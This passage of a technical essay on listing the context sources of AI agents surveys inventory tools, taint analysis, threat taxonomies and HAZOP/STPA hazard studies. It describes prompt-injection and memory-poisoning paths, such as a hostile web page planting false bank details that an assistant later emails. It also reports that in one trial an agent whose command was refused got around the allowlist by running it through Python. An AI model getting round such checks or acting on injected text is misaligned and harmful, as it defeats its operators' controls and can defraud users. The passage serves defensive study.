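When Li and colleagues reviewed all 161 rejected sources by hand, they found that CORA should have kept five. One was a language setting in the coding agent Aider, which CORA had wrongly classified as unable to carry an instruction. Five errors in 161 is a low rate, but a reader who saw only the final 282 could not have found them. An inventory should therefore include the rejected sources, with the reason for each rejection, and mark the 20 failed tests as unresolved.

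### A manual list is a best effort

To measure how much CORA misses, Li and colleagues spent 40 person-hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. They found 30 in Codex and 42 in Gemini CLI. CORA's code analysis found 28 of the Codex sources (93% recall) and 38 of the Gemini CLI sources (90%), and it reported one source that was not real.

These are good results, but they measure agreement with a manual list, and the people who made it can miss things too. The team allowed for this in one direction: before counting any extra source that CORA reported as a mistake, they checked it by hand. That does nothing about a source missing from both lists. If Codex had five such sources, CORA's true recall would be 28 out of 35, or 80%. Nor are the two lists independent, since a source that is hard to spot in the code is hard for both a person and a language model. (Statistical methods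 can estimate how many items both lists missed, under assumptions that a later section examines.)

The same problem affects research on ordinary programs. In *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026) compared four widely used tools for analysing Java programs. They note that real programs generally have no authoritative answer to check against, and that when two tools disagree, it is rarely clear which is right. In one example, a tool on its default settings omits a call that another tool finds in the same few lines of code.

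A manual list also goes out of date. The one for Codex describes version 0.120.0, and OpenAI has since released a new version in response to the findings.

### Sound and unsound analysis

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program could do in any run. A sound list of context sources would contain every real source and probably some that never occur, because a sound analysis has to include whatever it cannot rule out. CORA is unsound because it uses a language model to read the code, and the model can overlook a line and so miss a real source.

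Like language models, most conventional analysis tools are unsound in practice, meaning that they can miss code that runs. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and compared the results with what the apps did when they ran. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods (functions) that ran. The test runs exercised only 8% of the average app's methods, so the tools probably missed many more that the comparison could not detect. The 61% figure should not be applied to agents, because Android apps depend heavily on calls that the operating system makes, but it shows that a tool can fall far short of its theoretical guarantee.

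Static call graph tools seldom warn users about the calls they miss. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, collected 1,459 calls that three Java tools had missed, traced most of them to their causes, and used the causes to add warnings to the tools. In programs not used to develop the warnings, they flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness. An inventory of context sources could include similar warnings, for example wherever the harness computes a file name at runtime.

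Three things make a sound list especially hard to get for an agent.

**Dynamic loading.** A program can decide during a run which code to execute or which file to read. JavaScript can even run text as code, as *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) explains, and seven of the twelve harnesses are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. Instruction files can also be chosen during a run. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Mistral Vibe loads further instruction files when the agent reads something in the folders they apply to, and that OpenCode can load instructions from a web address. Somebody reading the code can find the rule for loading these files but cannot list the files, so the inventory should record the rule, such as "any file with this name in a folder above one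 that the agent reads".

Static analysis needs the source code. Li and colleagues could include Claude Code, which is closed source, only because its official package came with a source map, a debugging file that contained the source. Without such a file, a tester who can intercept the harness's network traffic may still be able to plant canaries, but has to guess where to plant them.

**Remote services.** CORA records each request as it leaves the harness, so it would not record any text that the model's provider added on its own servers. An outside tool server can also change its descriptions and replies without any change to the harness. An analyst can keep the list sound by treating each server as a source that may return anything, but such an entry gives a defender very little information.

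An engineer can still claim that the list is complete for a stated version of the code and configuration, provided it includes every remote service as a source of arbitrary text. That claim depends on how thoroughly somebody searched the code. The canary tests add little support because they mainly remove false entries.

### Following text from a source to an action

A list of sources does not show which tools their text can influence. Taint analysis, a standard way to find out, marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file. In an agent program, the analysis often cannot follow data past the model, because no line of code connects a prompt to the tool call the model makes in response.

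*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent program as a dependency graph. The nodes are the program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules, and the edges show which nodes can pass data or control to which others. Since nobody can predict the model's choices, the graph includes every tool call the program permits. AgentFlow builds the graph by recognising 143 constructs from five popular software kits for building agents.

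Among 5,399 Python projects, AgentFlow found 238 in which a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. The team checked a sample of 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the data did flow to the tool, but AgentFlow overestimated how dangerous the tool was. For example, some of these tools could only read from a database.

The risks that AgentFlow missed matter more for judging coverage. The team also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risk, and found that it had missed one in nine of the 100. The main reasons were custom code around the tools and tools that the program attached during a run. This does not mean that recall is 91%, because the unreported agents may greatly outnumber the reported ones. At the same rate, 1,000 unreported agents would contain about 90 missed risks. AgentFlow also excludes finished products such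 as Claude Code and OpenClaw, so it would help little with most of the harnesses that CORA examined.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, starts from sensitive operations and looks backwards for inputs that could influence them. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 such operations in 67 code repositories and evidence of an influencing input for 41% of them. The share varied from 84% for writing files to 2% for controlling a browser, though Cui warns that these differences partly reflect the analyser. The tool follows data only over short distances in the code, and Cui does not claim that it is sound, so the remaining 59% of operations, for which it found no connection, may not be safe.

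Finding a connection also does not prove that there is a vulnerability. Cui separately reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting a decision, and protections or limits on use kept the other 20 from qualifying.

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine static analysis with canaries. Their tool, TrustProbe, covers only one kind of source, skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. In 11 agents, it found 1,566 code paths that lead to sensitive operations. Test runs reached the operation on 1,150 of these paths, but the canary showed that text from the skill controlled what the operation did on only 104. All 104 produced the effect the testers were looking for.

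The drop from 1,566 to 104 is a reason not to treat every path in the code as a vulnerability. On four of the same agents, 98.5% of the reports from LLMSmith, an older tool that relies on static paths, were false. But TrustProbe has not shown that the other 1,462 paths are safe. It spent at most eight rounds of revision or 15 minutes on each group of paths, and it used the same model throughout. TrustProbe's 100% recall in the comparison with LLMSmith was guaranteed, because the reference list consisted of its own findings.

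Another TrustProbe result supports listing sources separately even when they can carry the same words. When TrustProbe sent the text of the skills behind the 104 confirmed cases as an ordinary user message, only 33 of the cases worked again. So a tester who pastes hostile text into the chat window has not tested the skills folder, and a coverage claim should name the source used in each test.

### The same paths under four models

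Li and colleagues also tested paths between sources. They paired each confirmed source with every other that has a higher role or a wider scope, such as a web page with a memory file, and treated each pair as a candidate path. For each path, they checked whether a harmless test instruction moved from the first source to the second and whether the agent acted on it in a later run. (How stored text behaves over many sessions is a separate subject.)

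Claude Code had 51 candidate paths. The harness and the list were the same in every test, and only the model changed:

| Model | Paths on which the instruction reached the second source | Paths on which it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 49 (96%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 40 (78%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 38 (75%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 31 (61%) |

A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the gap between 38 and 40 may be chance, but the gap between 31 and 49 is too large for that. On Gemini CLI, four models differed much less, with 65 to 73 of 102 paths taking effect. The choice of model seems to matter more in some harnesses than in others.

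Paths that failed in the test should stay on the list. Li and colleagues used simple, automatically written instructions and regard their count as a lower bound, because a human expert could probably get more of the paths to work.

### Asking the agent what it can do

People without access to an agent's code or network traffic can still query the agent itself. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), by Michael Samson, presents a tool for this called Agent Interrogator. It uses a language model to query an agent about its general capabilities, then about the specific tools behind each one.

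Samson tested Agent Interrogator on a deliberately vulnerable banking agent with two tools, and it found each tool in 19 of 20 runs. He then connected a set of Gmail tools from an outside server, which the agent's fixed prompts did not describe. The first nine tools it discovered appeared in all 20 runs, but later ones appeared in only 75%, 55% and finally 45% of runs. SANS Institute attributes the decline to the limit of five rounds of questioning that Samson had set for the tests. In 20 runs against an agent with no tools, Agent Interrogator reported none.

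Repeating the process helps. If each run independently has a 45% chance of detecting a tool, five runs would all miss it only about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). But repetition will not reveal a tool that the agent never mentions, perhaps because its instructions forbid it. Agent Interrogator also does not question tools that are agents, so it misses anything behind them.

The larger limitation of questioning is that it is designed to find tools rather than context sources. With the mail assistant, it might well find all four tools, and the answer about reading mail would point to one source. But nothing in the method would lead to the subject lines that the harness loads at the start of a session. Questioning helps a buyer check a vendor's list of tools, but it is a poor way to list everything the model reads.

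### A context manifest

Vendors have the agent's code and know which services it uses, but they often do not disclose its context sources clearly, and users may not know what the harness can load or when. Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a context manifest, which would list each context source with its role and scope and explain how the harness loads it. The manifest is modeled on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software.

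A manifest would probably help defenders more than attackers, because most of the twelve harnesses already publish their code, and a determined attacker can read it as CORA did.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what the manifest must contain. Without an agreed definition, existing bills of materials for AI software differ widely. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran four generators on the same 100 projects. AgentFlow listed 784 agents, a tool called Drako listed 141, and Cisco's tool listed 17. The fourth, from Trusera, listed no agents, although its inventory was the longest, with 3,615 entries that were mostly models, software packages and similar items.

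A useful manifest for the mail assistant would record that the harness loads the memory file in the system role at the start of every session, and that the model can write to that file. It would have a separate entry for the subject lines. If the vendor cannot list a source file by file, the entry would give the loading rule. The entry for an outside tool server would record that the server can return any text. Like any coverage claim, the manifest would also need to name the harness version, tools and settings it covers.

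Buyers could check the manifest themselves by planting a canary in a place it does not mention, such as the name of a mail folder, and looking for it in the request. One match would show that the manifest is incomplete. If nothing turned up, the buyer would know only about the places tested, but that is still more than most buyers can check today.

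## Checking the list against published threat taxonomies

Searching the harness's code finds text that reaches the model, but it can miss a whole kind of item if nobody thought to look for it. Comparing the list with published threat taxonomies is a second check that takes little effort. An analyst assigns every item on the list to a category and then asks why any category is still empty. The agent may have nothing of that kind, the assumed adversary may be unable to reach it, or the analyst may have forgotten it.

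*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attack surface of coding agents by what the adversary controls: files in the code repository, the agent's instructions and skills, tool interfaces, knowledge and memory, external services and execution dependencies, or the user's own input. The mail assistant has no code repository, so its inventory needs no entry in the first category. In the fifth, the inventory includes the mail server and the web, which are external services, but omits the software packages that the harness runs on. Someone who tampered with the package that decodes email could change what the model reads without sending any email. The search for context sources missed this package because the package handles text but is not where the text comes from.

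The record should give a reason for each empty category, and "we could not find out" should be a permitted reason. Zhu and colleagues followed this rule when they looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that 205 were implemented and 83 were absent, and left 112 unresolved. For closed-source products, 69 of the 130 combinations were unresolved. With a yes-or-no checklist, they would have had to guess at every unresolved combination.

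### One file in seven taxonomies

Other taxonomies divide an agent differently. Shahriar and colleagues split the agent's loop into eight stages, from perception to reflection, and place three persistent components outside it. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for assistants that order food and book travel, uses five surfaces, grouped by how much access the adversary has. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, follows the pipeline from prompt to supply chain.

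Dehghantanha also maps these attacks to two widely known lists. One is the software security foundation OWASP's ranking of ten risks for language model applications. The other is ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), a grid of seven layers by four time classes.

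The mail assistant's memory file has a different place in each:

| Taxonomy | What it divides | Where the memory file goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shahriar and colleagues | Eight stages and three lasting components | The memory component, which the retrieval stage reads |
| Zheng and colleagues | Five surfaces at three levels of access | Agent memory, for an adversary who can alter the agent's internal state |
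| Zhu and colleagues | Six kinds of resource | Knowledge and memory |
| Dehghantanha | Eight attack vectors along the pipeline | State and memory |
| OWASP list, 2025 edition | Ten risks | Prompt injection, and data and model poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | Poisoning of persistent memory |
| Chu | Seven layers by four time classes | The memory layer, usually in the class for later sessions |

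Six of the seven have a category for memory. The exception is the OWASP list, which, as Dehghantanha points out, has no dedicated category for agent memory or for messages between agents. An analyst using only that list could fill both of the relevant risks with hostile emails and never think of the file. (OWASP also publishes a separate list for agentic applications, which an analyst should check as well.)

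An analyst can overlook a surface even when a taxonomy has a category for it. Zheng and colleagues place agent memory among the surfaces that require access to the agent's internal state, but without that access, the owner of a web page can still get the mail assistant to save a false note. An analyst who assumes that all adversaries are outsiders and crosses off every surface that needs internal access will drop the memory file from the list. Reading the formal definition of an untrusted data item literally also excluded the memory file, because the adversary could not see it.

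### The LASM grid

Chu's seven layers are the trained model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed packages and tool servers, and governance, which covers logs and accountability. The four time classes depend on the gap between planting an attack and its effect. In the first three, the effect comes within the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth has no such limit and includes backdoors that lie dormant in the model's weights and gradual drift in the agent's behaviour.

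Chu searched for papers published from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so the grid contains 144 placements. An asterisk marks a cell that none of the survey's 15 classes of defence is claimed to cover.

| Layer | Same call | Same session | Later session | Dormant or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 13 | 9* | 4* | 6* |
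| Reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tools | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3* |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1* |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1* | 0* |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Seven cells have no published defence. Chu counts documented attacks in three of them, but the survey itself describes backdoor attacks on the trained model that belong in a fourth, the dormant cell of the top row. The cells without an asterisk are less secure than they look, because the grid records the coverage claimed for each defence. For example, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, are listed as covering all four time classes, although Chu thinks their coverage in practice is closer to the first.

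The bottom three layers in the two slowest classes make up six of the 28 cells but hold only nine of the 144 placements, or 6.3%. Chu concludes that researchers have neglected some of the most severe threats.

Chu coded all the papers, with no second coder to check the work. When a paper was hard to place, Chu chose the lower-numbered layer and the faster time class, which moved doubtful papers away from this corner. Chu also waived the usual citation threshold for 26 of the 44 papers from 2025 and 2026 because they addressed thinly covered areas, which had the opposite effect. Recoding the eight most doubtful papers changed the count for the corner by at most two, so the gap in the literature is probably real, though the count in any single cell is much less certain.

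These are counts of papers, so an empty cell may mean either that no attack is possible or that nobody has tried one. Shahriar and colleagues found that reflection, the stage where an agent evaluates its own output, is the least attacked part of the loop, and the same two explanations apply.

### The non-transferability theorem

Chu supports the division into layers with a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. If this held for real attacks, an attack on any layer without a control would go undetected, and a defender would need a control in every row of the grid.

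The appendix gives the exact statement. Let $X_i$ be the data present at layer $i$. A defence $d$ at that layer is "pure" if $X_i$ alone determines whether it raises an alert. An attack $a$ is "localised" at layer $j$ if its payload appears only there and the distribution of the data at every other layer stays the same. Then, for $i \neq j$,

$$\Pr[d \text{ alerts under } a] = \Pr[d \text{ alerts under no attack}].$$

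The defence's only input is $X_i$, and a localised attack by definition does not change the distribution of $X_i$, so the defence raises alerts exactly as often as it would without the attack.

This is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the definition of "localised". In the main text, Chu assumes only that the attacker introduces the payload at a single layer and that no two layers share the same kind of data, then infers that the payload causes no observable change at the other layers. That does not follow, because data of one kind can still affect data of another. For example, a false account number in a memory file can end up in an outgoing email.

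In the earlier example, a hostile web page caused a note with a supplier's false bank details to be saved. A week later, the harness loads the note into the context, and the assistant emails the false details to a colleague in accounts. A control at the tool layer could block any email containing an account number not on a fixed list. This defence is pure, since it reads only the outgoing tool call, and it would catch the attack even though the payload was stored in memory.

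The theorem does not apply to the attack as a whole, because the attack is not localised. It does apply during the week in between, when the note sits in the file and the control on outgoing mail has nothing to detect. But an attack that stayed localised in memory permanently would never change anything the assistant sends.

Chu acknowledges much of this in the appendix, which excludes controls that read several layers, attacks whose payload spans layers, and effects that the agent carries from one layer to another. For the last, Chu gives the example of safety training, which changes the model's weights and thereby its reasoning. The exclusion seems much broader than that example, since an agent carries text between layers every time it reads a tool result or saves a memory.

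Elsewhere in the survey, Chu writes that dangerous attacks often span several layers, and sketches three such chains. One starts with a tool result, passes through memory and ends as a failure of accountability. In a worked example, a help-desk agent stores an instruction hidden in a customer's PDF and approves a fraudulent refund six weeks later. Chu concludes that the memory and tool surfaces are "not orthogonal". That is hard to reconcile with using the theorem to argue that each layer needs its own control.

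Given the theorem, it is still useful for a defender to write down what data each control reads. A filter on the user's messages, for example, does not check the text of a fetched page.

It would help to record, for each item in the list, both the layer where the adversary's data enters and the layer where it takes effect. Chu lets a paper occupy several cells, but marks in both the tool and memory rows could mean either that a tool result corrupts memory or that a memory corrupts a tool call. Seven layers give 42 ordered pairs of different layers ($7 \times 6$), few enough to go through by hand. Some effects may still not fit clearly in any layer. For example, a saved note could shift the model's internal activations, which are neither trained weights nor written reasoning.

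### What a filled grid is worth

If every cell has an entry or a reason for being empty, somebody has considered the known categories. This does not show that the categories cover every possibility, because researchers drew them up from attacks and components they already knew about. An "other" row would make any taxonomy exhaustive, but nobody could check that row.

Agreement between taxonomies is weak evidence too, because they draw on much of the same literature. The taxonomies by Chu, Shahriar et al., Zheng et al. and Zhu et al. all cite AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. A kind of attack missing from the shared literature could easily be missing from all four.

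A filled cell is also weak evidence that anyone tested the surface thoroughly. Zhu and colleagues test five of their six surfaces, leaving out the user's input so that the user's request stays legitimate. Only one of their 23 tasks covers knowledge and memory. For that task they plant false records in a database, and every trial starts in a fresh container, so the benchmark never tests a note that survives into a later session. The mail assistant's developer could truthfully report a result for "knowledge and memory" without having tested anything like the memory file.

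Ticks for defences are no more reliable, because two harnesses can get the same tick for a setting that works in only one of them. Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, all with the same model, GLM-5.2, and compared results with each security setting on and off where the harness allowed it. Turning on the setting that restricts which files the agent can read or change cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to zero in Codex, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code.

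In the trials with Qwen Code, the agent also got around the team's list of allowed commands. The harness correctly refused to run a hostile checking program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list.

Taxonomy maintainers can't reasonably be expected to prove their lists complete. Shared lists still help people catch careless omissions, like the missing software package, and compare claims. Dehghantanha recommends a compact set of tests mapped to OWASP and ATLAS, with a fixed number of trials for each attack vector, so that testers can directly compare different agents and successive releases.

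Such comparisons have already exposed gaps. Zhu and colleagues compared ten earlier studies of coding agents against their six surfaces and found that none had tested knowledge and memory. Chu found that none of ten agent security benchmarks tested attacks that take effect in a later session. That gap may be starting to close, since Zhu and colleagues describe a benchmark, SkillHarm, that examines changes to skills that persist across sessions. Each benchmark may have been clear about its own scope, but a shared omission is much easier to see when all the benchmarks are on one grid.

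An analyst will get more from two taxonomies that divide the agent differently, such as one by resource and one by time, than from two that both follow the pipeline. The record should also name the edition of each taxonomy, because the same label can refer to different threats. LLM03 is training data poisoning in the 2023 OWASP list that Chu uses, but supply chain in the 2025 list.

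## Running a guideword hazard study on the agent

Threat taxonomies come from attacks that researchers have already seen. Chemical engineers often have to find problems in a plant before it is built, so they start from the design. In their usual method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they go through the design part by part and ask how each part could depart from its purpose. In a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses that people want to prevent and look for decisions that could lead to them.

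Both methods give the analyst a grid to fill in, so they appeal to anyone who wants to claim that a list is complete.

### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team divides the design into study nodes, such as the pipe between two tanks. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, meaning what should happen there, and the attributes that matter, such as flow and temperature. It then combines each attribute with each guideword from a fixed list. For example, "no" and "flow" make "no flow", and the team discusses what could stop the flow, what would happen next and which safeguards exist. If the safeguards look too weak, the team assigns someone to improve them.

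The discussion needs several people because no one knows the whole system. A leader takes the team through the grid, and a recorder writes down the results. For the mail assistant, the others might be a harness developer, someone who has tested the language model, a security engineer and a regular user. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers definition, preparation, examination sessions, and documentation and follow-up.

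*Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, an introduction to the method, recommends holding the study when the design is "fairly firm", so that the team can answer its questions while changes are still cheap. An agent whose users keep adding tools never reaches that stage, so the team has to pick one version to study.

HAZOP also works on programmable electronic systems. The British defence standard *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), since replaced by a later edition, has one section on attributes and another on how to interpret combinations of attributes and guidewords. Software teams need this guidance because "reverse" has an obvious meaning for the flow of a liquid but not for a saved note.

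### Two flows of the mail assistant

Two of the mail assistant's flows involve its memory. In the first, the model saves text to the memory file. The design intent is that when the user states a lasting preference or fact, the model promptly saves a correct note of it. In the second, the harness loads the file into the context. The design intent is that every note arrives unchanged at the start of each session.

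Three attributes seem enough for a first attempt: the content of the text, its origin and the timing of the transfer. The standard list has 11 guidewords, and the last four concern time and order. The table gives one deviation for each guideword in each flow.

| Guideword | Saving text to memory | Loading memory into the context |
|---|---|---|
| No | The user states a preference and the model saves nothing | The harness cannot open the file and starts without it |
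| More | The model saves a whole email instead of one sentence | The file has grown so long that it leaves little room for other text |
| Less | The model saves only one of three preferences | The harness cuts the file off at a fixed length |
| As well as (something extra) | The note mixes the user's words with a sentence from a web page | The harness also loads notes from another user's account |
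| Part of (something missing) | The note says to pay a supplier but omits "once accounts has approved it" | The notes arrive with no record of who supplied them |
| Reverse (the opposite) | The note says monthly invoices when the user asked for quarterly ones | Text from the session overwrites the file |
| Other than (something else instead) | The model saves a stranger's false bank details as the supplier's | The harness loads a different file with the same name |
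| Early | The model saves a preference while the user is still deciding | The harness loads the file while another session is still writing to it |
| Late | The model saves a preference that the user has since changed | A new note first appears several sessions later |
| Before (wrong order) | The model saves new bank details before anyone has checked them | The notes come before the built-in instructions |
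| After (wrong order) | The model saves the user's preference only after reading a hostile web page | The notes come after the user's request |

The table includes both attacks and ordinary faults, because a HAZOP team looks for deviations whatever their cause. The false bank details appear under "other than". The missing condition under "part of" is a new problem, and it could lead the assistant to tell a colleague to pay an unapproved invoice even without an attacker.

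### What "every cell was considered" means

The table shows 22 deviations, each taken from whichever attribute made most sense. The full grid combines every guideword with every attribute and every flow. With $G$, $A$ and $F$ for the three sets, the number of cells is

$$|G| \times |A| \times |F| = 11 \times 3 \times 2 = 66.$$

At five minutes a cell, the team would need five and a half hours to cover all 66 combinations. If the team then reports that it considered every cell, it means that it recorded either a deviation or a reason why none makes sense for each one.

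That is useful because a reviewer can check it. But a cell can hold many deviations, each deviation can have many causes, and the team may have thought of only one.

The grid also treats deviations one at a time. The 66 cells form 2,145 pairs ($66 \times 65 / 2$), and some pairs are worse than either deviation alone. If a note mixes the user's words with a stranger's sentence, a careful model might still discount the stranger's part, but it cannot tell the two apart if the notes also arrive with no record of who supplied them. The introduction to HAZOP describes the guidewords as ensuring that the design is explored "in every conceivable way", a claim that is too strong even for these two flows.

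### A harmless preference that no cell catches

Suppose the user prefers quarterly invoices, and the model saves exactly that. A week later, the user asks for a summary of a contract. The assistant gives the summary and also emails it to a colleague, which it would not have done without the note about invoices in its context. (A later section covers an experiment on preferences that change an agent's tool calls.)

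The team would miss this, because they would write "no deviation" in all 66 cells. The note is correct and complete, it came from the user, and the model and harness saved and loaded it on time, so both flows match their design intent.

The grid includes the problem only after somebody adds a fourth attribute, "influence on unrelated decisions", with an intended value of zero. Combining it with "more" gives a deviation for the second flow, in which a loaded note changes an unrelated decision. The new attribute adds 22 cells, for a total of 88. Most of the new cells are useless, since no note can have less than zero influence, but one useful cell is enough to make the team ask whether a note can affect unrelated decisions. The team would then have to test the model to find out.

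A team might also get close by adding a third flow, in which the model reads the context and chooses a tool call. The guideword "other than" would then give "the model chooses a call that the request did not need". That describes the effect, but the team would still have to think of causes, and most people would suggest a hostile email or a misunderstood request long before a true note about invoices.

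The grid is complete only for the guidewords, attributes and flows that the team chose. The guidewords are standard, so a reviewer can look them up, but the attributes depend on what the team already thinks can matter. The team will probably add an attribute such as "influence on unrelated decisions" only after seeing an agent misbehave in this way.

### STPA on the same assistant

STPA gives the analyst less freedom in choosing what to examine, because each step follows from the one before. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT, describes four steps:

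1. The analyst names the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. One loss for the mail assistant is that a colleague pays a thief. A matching hazard is that an email from the user's account contains false payment details.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The user instructs the model and answers approval prompts, the harness allows or blocks tool calls, and the model operates the tools. Results travel back as feedback.
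3. For each control action, the analyst lists the ways it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe action, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how it could come about. The analyst also covers cases where the controller acts safely but something else goes wrong.

The third step uses four fixed types. For the model's action "send mail", they give:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
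|---|---|
| Not provided | The model does not send a fraud warning when the user has asked for one |
| Provided | The model sends payment details to a colleague when they came from a stranger's web page |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The model sends payment details before the user has checked them |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because sending an email is a single event |

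Each entry needs a context, usually the part after "when", because sending mail is not unsafe in itself. The context has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. "When the model thinks the details are genuine" would be a cause, which belongs in step four.

A fetched web page would appear on the diagram as feedback, since the site's owner has no authority over the assistant. During a prompt injection, the model treats this feedback as an instruction. The *STPA Handbook* warns that beginners confuse control with feedback but adds that the mistake usually does little harm. An analyst who misses a problem among the control actions will find it in step four, when looking for faults in the feedback.

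STPA-Sec, the security variant, keeps the same steps and includes deliberate causes. For security, the handbook itself adds only that, at step four, the analyst also considers whether and how an adversary could introduce a flaw in the controller's decision-making. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that STPA does not need to separate intentional from unintentional causes, because the aim is to eliminate every scenario that leads to the loss. That is sensible for designing controls, but an analyst who wants to claim coverage should still record who could cause each scenario, because the analyst has to specify which adversary the claim covers.

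### Why four types are enough

The handbook describes the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". The claim holds, and the argument is short.

At any moment, a controller is either issuing a given action or not issuing it. Let $p(t)$ be 1 if the controller is issuing the action at time $t$, and 0 if it is not. Let $N$ be the times when the action's absence leads to a hazard, and $H$ the times when its presence does. The controller's behaviour is unsafe exactly when, for some $t$,

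$$\big(t \in N \text{ and } p(t) = 0\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(t \in H \text{ and } p(t) = 1\big).$$

A controller either provides an action or doesn't, so "not provided" and "provided" already cover everything. The other two types split these cases further. If the controller issues an action when no version of it would have been safe, the type is "provided". If some version would have been safe, the one issued must differ from it in its start, its end or its content. A wrong start belongs to the third type and a wrong end to the fourth. The handbook puts wrong content, such as braking too hard or in the wrong direction, under "provided".

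This proof concerns the categories and gives little evidence about whether an analyst will find what belongs in them. Early applications of STPA did not include the phrase "applied too long". STPA's developers added it in 2011, after a more systematic procedure found unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed. Those actions already fit the category of actions "provided" when they should not have been, but nothing had prompted analysts to think of them.

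A set of categories can easily be exhaustive if one category is very large. For the mail assistant, "provided" covers every harmful email the model could send, including the unwanted summary of the contract. The formal attack surface metric was similarly complete because its definition of an attack was broad enough to include almost anything.

### The parts of STPA that stay open

The completeness of the four types depends on everything the analyst wrote down earlier, starting with the losses. If nobody lists cost as a loss, an attack that only increases the agent's token use leads to no hazard, so no control action counts as unsafe because of it. The handbook partly addresses this by advising analysts who find a worrying action that fits none of the hazards to consider adding a new hazard. But this works only if the analyst has already thought of the action.

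The control structure may also be incomplete at first. An analysis can begin with a single controller, action and process, and according to the handbook, later steps should reveal missing feedback. The handbook also notes that the diagram typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as a fire spreading between neighbouring components. A control diagram of an agent has a similar gap. The note about invoices and the request for a summary are in the same context, where one can affect how the model processes the other, but an ordinary control diagram has no arrow between them.

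The analyst must also choose the variables that make up a context. Three yes-or-no variables might be enough for "send mail": whether the recipient is an outsider, whether any of the text came from a stranger, and whether the user asked for this email. These give eight contexts, and the model can send or not send in each, so there are 16 rows to check. Adding a fourth variable, whether the model's input includes an unrelated note, doubles the table to 32 rows.

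A program can generate all the rows, but only from variables someone has supplied. *FSTPA-I* formalizes this part of STPA, but the engineer still has to specify the state variables and their possible values, the timing of control actions and the safety constraints. The table is complete relative to those inputs, as the HAZOP grid was complete relative to its attributes.

Loss scenarios are the hardest part to close. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides them into four classes, depending on where in the control loop something goes wrong. For the unsafe email with false payment details, they might look like this:

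| Class | What goes wrong | Scenario for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The information is right but the controller acts unsafely | The note says that the details came from an unknown website, and the model sends them anyway |
| 2 | The information is wrong or inadequate | The note does not record where the details came from |
| 3 | The controller acts safely but the process receives the unsafe command | The model cancels the email, but the mail tool sends an earlier draft from its queue |
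| 4 | The process behaves unsafely without the command | A forwarding rule in the mailbox sends the details to the colleague |

The third and fourth classes do not begin with a bad decision by the model, so a list of the model's unsafe actions would not be enough to explain them. The harmless preference belongs in the first class. All the information is right, and the analyst has to explain why the model would still make a bad decision. STPA therefore has a place for this problem, unlike the original HAZOP grid, but the analyst still has to think of the cause.

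Thomas uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show how obvious a missing scenario can look afterwards. The lander's legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors briefly signalled a touchdown. The computer then shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander fell to the surface. Every part had worked as designed, but the software lacked a rule against cutting the engines without an active landing signal. A safety assessment based on component failures had missed this.

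The team can refine a scenario by asking experts why it might happen, or by working through a model of how the controller interprets information and makes decisions. Thomas labels some of the resulting examples "not a checklist", and several of the lists of causes end in "etc.".

Thomas also lists 14 applications of the new process, in fields including nuclear power, aircraft and software, and reports that each time it found critical scenarios or causes that people had previously overlooked. This is good evidence that the added structure helps, although it comes from the designer of the process. It also shows that the earlier lists were incomplete, sometimes after serious work by experts. Thomas believes the formal structure could support mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. Such proofs seem possible for the four classes but much harder for the causes within them.

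### How much do real teams miss?

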